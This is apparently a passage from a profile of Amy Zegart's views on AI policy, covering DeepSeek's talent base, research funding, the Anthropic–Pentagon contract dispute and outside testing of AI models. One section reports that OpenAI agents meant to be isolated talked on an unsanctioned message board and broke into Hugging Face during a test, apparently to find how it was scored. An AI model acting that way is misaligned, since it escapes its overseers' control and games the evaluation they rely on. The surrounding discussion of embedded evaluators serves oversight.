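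Zegart's new view also affected how she judged the Trump administration. When Economy asked whether it was serious about AI, Zegart said the administration was right to emphasize "AI opportunity, not just AI safety". The Biden administration had understandably started from the risks, she said, but circumstances had changed, partly because of DeepSeek. She was most excited about the opportunity in education, because AI is "the ultimate patient tutor" and doesn't get annoyed when a student asks the same question for the fifth time. She still wanted guardrails, but she now worried mostly that America would be too slow. In 2023 she had warned that people paid too little attention to the problem of "too much AI", and she had worried about a few companies controlling the technology.

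### Who built DeepSeek

Zegart thinks national strength increasingly depends on "knowledge power", the ability to innovate. The Pentagon has maps that show how many tanks and missiles each country has, and she wanted a similar map of AI researchers. So she asked Emerson Johnston, a master's student at Stanford, to find out everything she could about the 223 people named on DeepSeek's five papers.

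They found usable career data on 201 of them. Zegart called it the most disconcerting finding that 111 of these had only ever trained or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some tie to an American institution, and 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States. Together, the 49 had been at 65 institutions in 26 states.

The figures Zegart gave Economy match the white paper, but one differs from the short version HAI published in May, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025). She said 98 percent of the researchers had significant training in China, while the short version puts the share with any Chinese affiliation at 89 percent. Her percentage is probably right, because the white paper's count is 197 of 201, or 98 percent. The 89 percent may come from mistakenly dividing 197 by 222, the number of authors in one of the white paper's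 charts. But "significant training" is too strong, because the study counted any past or current affiliation, including a job.

She also described the method more grandly to Economy than in the white paper, saying that Johnston had built AI tools to search the internet for everything about the authors. The white paper's data come from OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, and Johnston and Zegart processed them with their own scripts. A publication catalog can miss a student who spent two years abroad without publishing, so it can't show that someone has, in Zegart's words, "spent their entire life inside China".

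A catalog can also mix up people with the same name. The American institutions on the list include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers. Zegart found the spread unusual and said she didn't know whether it was deliberate. Economy suggested that not everyone can get into Stanford, and recalled that DeepSeek's founder had talked about hiring from many fields. Some of these entries could belong to other people. The paper's description of its method includes no check against résumés. If such errors are common, the true number with American experience is lower than 49, which would strengthen Zegart's point about homegrown talent.

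The study supports her less well on experience. She said that DeepSeek's researchers were young but not "green", and that they were better on average than OpenAI's. But the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, while the median OpenAI author on the o1 report had 338. The median was higher for the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers (501) and for the 49 with American ties (565). The 31 were also more international than the rest, and half of the 28 whose careers are known had spent time outside China.

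A bigger problem is that the sample includes only people who worked on a DeepSeek paper, so it leaves out the Chinese researchers who moved to the United States and joined American companies. Most of DeepSeek's American-trained researchers went back to China, much as one would expect of people who work for a Chinese company, so the finding doesn't show how many researchers the United States keeps. But the sample is good evidence that China can now train most of the people it needs to build a model close to the frontier.

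That finding held up in June 2026, when the Hoover Institution published an update by Johnston and Zegart covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors whose careers are known, 53.5 percent had worked or studied only in China. The 80 with American ties were again the most cited group, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to remain there.

### Professors, chips and schools

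In 2022 Zegart's main worry about talent was that American universities were losing it to domestic companies. She told the Combating Terrorism Center that America was "eating our seed corn", because two-thirds of the people who earned AI doctorates in 2019 had gone to industry, leaving too few professors to teach the next generation. She wanted the government to pay for researchers and computing power at universities. She argued that academics can work on ideas that might matter in 20 years, while companies look for products they can sell soon. One of her Stanford colleagues told doctoral students to pitch their dissertation topics around Silicon Valley, and rejected any topic that investors wanted to fund.

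By 2025 she had added China to the argument. She told Economy that China was investing in universities and basic research for the long term, the approach that had made the United States the leading innovator after World War II. Meanwhile Washington was cutting back, and federal research spending as a share of GDP was a third of its 1960s peak. Her examples of what such spending can achieve included Google, which grew out of a federally funded university project on digital libraries, and the MRI scanner, whose underlying science dates from the 1940s. An MRI scan in 2001 found her father's kidney cancer and gave him more than 20 extra years.

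She put some of the blame on universities. She said that complaints about their intellectual monoculture were true, and that universities had explained their work so badly that major technology executives asked her why basic research mattered.

Total American research spending remains high, at about 3.4 percent of the economy in 2024, according to Agarwal in *America's STEM Talent Pipelines Are Under Strain*. Businesses account for most of it, so Zegart's case depends on her claim that they neglect basic research. DeepSeek is an awkward example for that claim because it is a private company that, in her telling, reproduced something that already existed. It relies heavily on Chinese universities for its staff, but its success doesn't show what another billion dollars for basic science would buy.

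Economy asked what she would recommend to the administration. Zegart started with schools, calling their weakness a national security crisis. The United States ranked 34th in the world in math, she said, and its share of top performers was half of Canada's and a third of South Korea's. She wanted standards and tests to measure progress against them. In 2026 FASEB, a federation of biology societies, pointed to continued declines in school math and science from pre-pandemic levels. But the lead in the AI race is a few months, and a ten-year-old who gets better math lessons now won't finish a doctorate until around 2040.

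Attracting foreigners works faster, and both the white paper and the conversation call for more of it. But international enrollment in U.S. science and engineering programs fell 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to FASEB. The Quincy Institute argues that limits on Chinese students risk hurting American research more than they hurt China.

Zegart next recommended treating computing power as national infrastructure, like the highways of the 1950s. She repeated her 2024 comparison of Princeton's 300 Nvidia chips with Meta's 350,000, adding that Princeton had to dip into its endowment to pay for them. Princeton University (2026) confirms that its endowment supports the cluster. Zegart said a bipartisan bill to give universities more computing power had support under both Trump and Biden but had stalled in Congress. She also wanted the United States to pool talent, data and computing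 power with its allies.

Economy wondered whether DeepSeek had weakened the case for all these chips by showing that researchers could do more with less. Zegart agreed in part. She said doctoral students in computer science were excited about DeepSeek because it meant they could do interesting work with less compute than they had thought. But the gap between universities and the big companies, she said, "ain't nothing". It has probably grown since, because the Carnegie Endowment estimates that the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. When Economy suggested that Nvidia could sell chips to universities at a discount, Zegart liked the idea and said companies in general should think about what they could do for the country as well as for their shareholders.

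## Appearances from late 2025 to October 2026: company power, war and outside testing

In November 2025 the producer Morgan Childs interviewed Zegart about spy entertainment, espionage in the age of AI and intelligence policy, for SPYSCAPE's *True Spies Debriefs* (2025). Over the next year, two events turned her attention to the power of AI companies. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and then OpenAI's software broke into another company's systems.

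She discussed the break-in with Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute and hosts its podcast, *World Class*. Morgan (2026) summarizes the conversation in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*, published on October 22. Kahl began with the book on political risk that Zegart was finishing with Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Zegart said three things had supported the international order of the past 80 years: the trade rules and institutions agreed at Bretton Woods, American policies that helped other economies grow to combat communism, and American security guarantees. She said all three had "come undone" and the old order wasn't coming back.

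### A technological Pearl Harbor

Territory, armies, oil, ships and steel once made a country a great power. In Morgan's summary of Zegart's view, these still matter, but countries now also compete for data, knowledge and algorithms. Private companies increasingly have the expertise in frontier technology that governments lack. Zegart thinks this creates blind spots in national defense and could leave the United States open to a technological Pearl Harbor by a rival such as China.

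Zegart had discussed Pearl Harbor earlier, in the Hoover Institution's *Pearl Harbor And US Intelligence* (2024), where she described how the failures before the Japanese attack led Washington to restructure its intelligence agencies. That attack was obvious once it had happened, but a government with an AI model that could break into American networks would have good reason to keep it secret, so the United States might not know that it had been surprised. DeepSeek, her example of a near miss in 2025, was easier to notice because the company published its work.

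In a summer 2026 episode, Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Kahl had asked the two companies' heads of national security policy how far ahead the United States was. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months, and Sasha Baker of OpenAI guessed about six. Chhabra thought it could be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies stopped training their models on the answers of American models. Raschka's later figure for Kimi, about two months, is much lower. Anthropic campaigns for export controls on chips, so it has a stake in how people see the race. A government that can't make its own estimate has to rely on people like Chhabra, which supports Zegart's point about who has the knowledge.

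Kahl and Zegart also discussed how intelligence agencies can keep up. In her policy brief for HAI, Zegart recommends making it much easier for them to hire people who understand other countries' technology and can make better use of America's own. Baker told Kahl she would like the government to have ten times as much technical expertise in testing models. Chhabra said low government pay was less of an obstacle than people think, because many AI researchers would volunteer if they knew officials would listen. Both he and Baker had moved from the Biden administration to AI companies.

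### Factories as a signal

Zegart's argument about factories starts with Russian drones probing NATO's airspace while American stocks of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming weapons, run low. According to Morgan, she argues that the factory that makes the spears may become a country's most credible signal of resolve, more so than the tip of the spear.

There is a good case for this. Cheap drones can make a defender use up expensive missiles, and an enemy who knows roughly how many are left can wait until they are gone. Waiting is pointless if a factory can replace them quickly. A factory is also hard to bluff with because it costs a lot and takes years to build, whereas a government can send a warship somewhere for show and call it home a month later.

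Pearl Harbor is awkward evidence for her, though, because Japan's leaders knew about American industry and attacked anyway, even though American shipyards went on to replace the losses and build the fleet that defeated Japan. Factories show that a country could fight a long war, but they don't show that it would fight for a particular ally. The episode's recommended reading includes Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, which makes the case for a different signal. Schelling argued that the small American garrison in West Berlin deterred the Soviet Union because an attack would have killed Americans and drawn Washington into the war.

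If factories are the best signal, China may be sending a stronger one than the United States. Chhabra spoke of an American "deficit in manufacturing" and hoped AI could help American defense factories catch up with China's. Zegart also has an interest in this, because she sits on the board of Kratos, which makes military drones.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a deal with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The contract required the Pentagon to follow Anthropic's usage policy, as *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* explains. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked instead to use the models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to guarantee that it wouldn't use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons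 that kill without a human in the loop, but the Pentagon refused.

In late February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday evening to give in. According to Politico's report of the meeting, which the economist David Henderson quotes in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could stop government contractors from working with it, and to force it to work with the Pentagon under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, and Hegseth applied the label. In a defense of Anthropic, Robert Wiblin points out that Hegseth could simply have ended the contract. In late March a federal court declared the Pentagon's measures unlawful and temporarily blocked them, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

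Zegart criticized Anthropic in an essay published on the day of Hegseth's deadline. She did so again on March 30 in her part of *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), an HAI article made up of separate pieces by five Stanford scholars. She wrote that a company "elected by nobody" shouldn't dictate how the government protects its citizens, and that "'Go ask Dario if that's OK' is not a workable military doctrine." She compared Anthropic to the maker of an F-35 part demanding a veto over how the military uses the jet.

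Henderson replied to her February essay that Anthropic had only stated its own limits, and that the Pentagon was free to find another supplier and had done so. He added that nobody elects soldiers either, and that a volunteer army lets people stay out if they disapprove of how the government might use them. The contract's history also weakens the F-35 comparison. If the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's policy in 2025, Anthropic was defending existing terms when it refused to drop them.

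Henderson's argument is strongest when there are many suppliers. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and Pentagon users estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, according to Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*. A company in that position has far more influence than a single recruit, and Zegart was right to worry about that influence. But the Pentagon could reduce it by keeping several suppliers, without making any of them give up their limits.

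Curt Langlotz, a professor of radiology, agreed with Zegart that private companies shouldn't determine military strategy. But he wrote that the government shouldn't threaten a company's existence because its values differ from those of government leaders. Zegart's five points leave out the Pentagon's threats, a serious omission in an argument about democratic accountability.

### Surveillance and the human in the loop

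Zegart called Anthropic's talk of mass surveillance "misleading fear-mongering". She wrote that the Pentagon had never said it intended to break the rules on surveillance of Americans, and that its intelligence work is directed at foreign adversaries and constrained by law and oversight.

Two of her fellow contributors gave reasons to doubt this reassurance. Langlotz wrote that the public probably understands "mass surveillance" much more broadly than federal regulations define it. A ban might stop the government from collecting data on citizens' behavior but still let it analyze similar data bought from companies. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at HAI, pointed out that the federal government does buy such data and that most people don't know it. The Pentagon could therefore obey the law and still do something many Americans would call mass surveillance, and Anthropic's guarantee would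 have mattered most in those cases.

King also recalled that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, secretly collected Americans' communications without warrants after September 11. Zegart said in 2022 that Congress oversees the spy agencies badly.

She objected to keeping humans in the loop, saying that AI already outperforms people in some combat scenarios. She argued that a rigid rule could put the United States at a disadvantage even when it was only trying to intercept an incoming nuclear missile. In 2022 she had wanted a deliberate pause before machines acted in combat. Her missile example is persuasive but narrow, because a contract could allow autonomous missile defense and still forbid autonomous attacks on people. Gupta reports that Anthropic considers today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that more reliable models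 could remove.

Gupta, a master's student at Stanford, mentions warnings by HAI faculty and fellows but doesn't name Zegart. The research he cites supports her doubts about human control, for a different reason. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a wrong answer. Gupta concludes that people need enough time and context to challenge the machine, and suggests adding friction to the design. Zegart proposed something similar in 2022, but added friction can't help when people have only minutes to respond to a missile.

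The other two contributors focused less on the contract. Michele Elam, a professor of English, wanted Congress, the courts, universities and civil society to share decisions about AI with presidents and chief executives. She noted that the administration had called Claude too dangerous to use while using it in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran. Her students were asking whether the government would take or destroy what they built if it disagreed with them.

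Russ Altman, the bioengineer who hosted Zegart's 2024 podcast appearance, wrote about software that designs drugs and can also design toxins. He would continue to publish such work, but he wants the companies that make DNA and proteins to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He also wants civilians to control these decisions and to state when the government will never use such tools. Zegart could accept such limits more easily than Anthropic's because the government would set them.

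The dispute hasn't shown that a supplier's limits are unworkable. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, in June 2026 the Pentagon was phasing out Anthropic's models, but the National Security Agency had kept its contract and reportedly respected both of the company's limits.

### What outsiders learned about the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

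Morgan writes that Kahl and Zegart discussed what the break-in shows about concentrated corporate power and why frontier models need independent testing. The investigation shows what outsiders can add. Before METR published its findings, Baker had told Kahl that the model was determined to complete its task and knew that Hugging Face held the answer key. If the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, moving the answer key might not have stopped them.

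OpenAI still had considerable control over the investigation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor, Greenblatt, to work at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the period they would examine and could redact their report, although METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. METR acknowledged, in remarks reported by The Decoder, that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would cover whether particular training runs had caused the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would work.

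The incident also exposes a gap in Zegart's 2023 call for outsiders to test models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company building it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this proposal because it is trying to become one of those evaluators.

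### The argument over terms

In September 2026 the chief executives of the leading AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would examine how a company monitors its own agents, what it allows them to do and whether its models behave as intended.

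Access has been a problem for years. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited use of a model, little information and little time. But even an evaluator with an employee's access may miss a danger if the test is outdated. Baker told Kahl that models were outgrowing the existing tests and that new ones took a lot of time, data and expertise to create. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) also reports doubts about the science of testing and the evaluators' independence.

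More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on independence. It says evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Zegart had suggested that universities and HAI do the testing. A university with large research contracts from AI companies might not meet these conditions.

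She had also wanted the government to pay for independent research on AI models. Kahl asked his guests about a different plan, which he attributed to Google, for an auditing body that the industry would fund but not govern. Chhabra called it one of several workable options. Baker compared it to FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Industry money could attract better staff than government salaries do, but companies would have to be barred from withdrawing it after a bad report.

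Chhabra expected the government to want its own tests as well, including some that it wouldn't share with an outside body. Those tests would be independent of the companies but not public. In a voluntary program, intelligence agencies, mainly the National Security Agency, test models for 30 days before release under classified rules. Zegart has spent her career trying to judge these agencies from outside. Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who has joined OpenAI, is alarmed by the program. He fears that the agencies could end up testing models the public doesn't know exist against standards nobody can disclose.

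On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments AI companies had made to President Trump.

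Even full access might achieve little. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations inside companies may have little effect if the findings carry little weight in decisions about developing new models. OpenAI signed its agreements voluntarily, Mowshowitz noted, so an assessor who finds a serious problem may still have to rely on the company to fix it.
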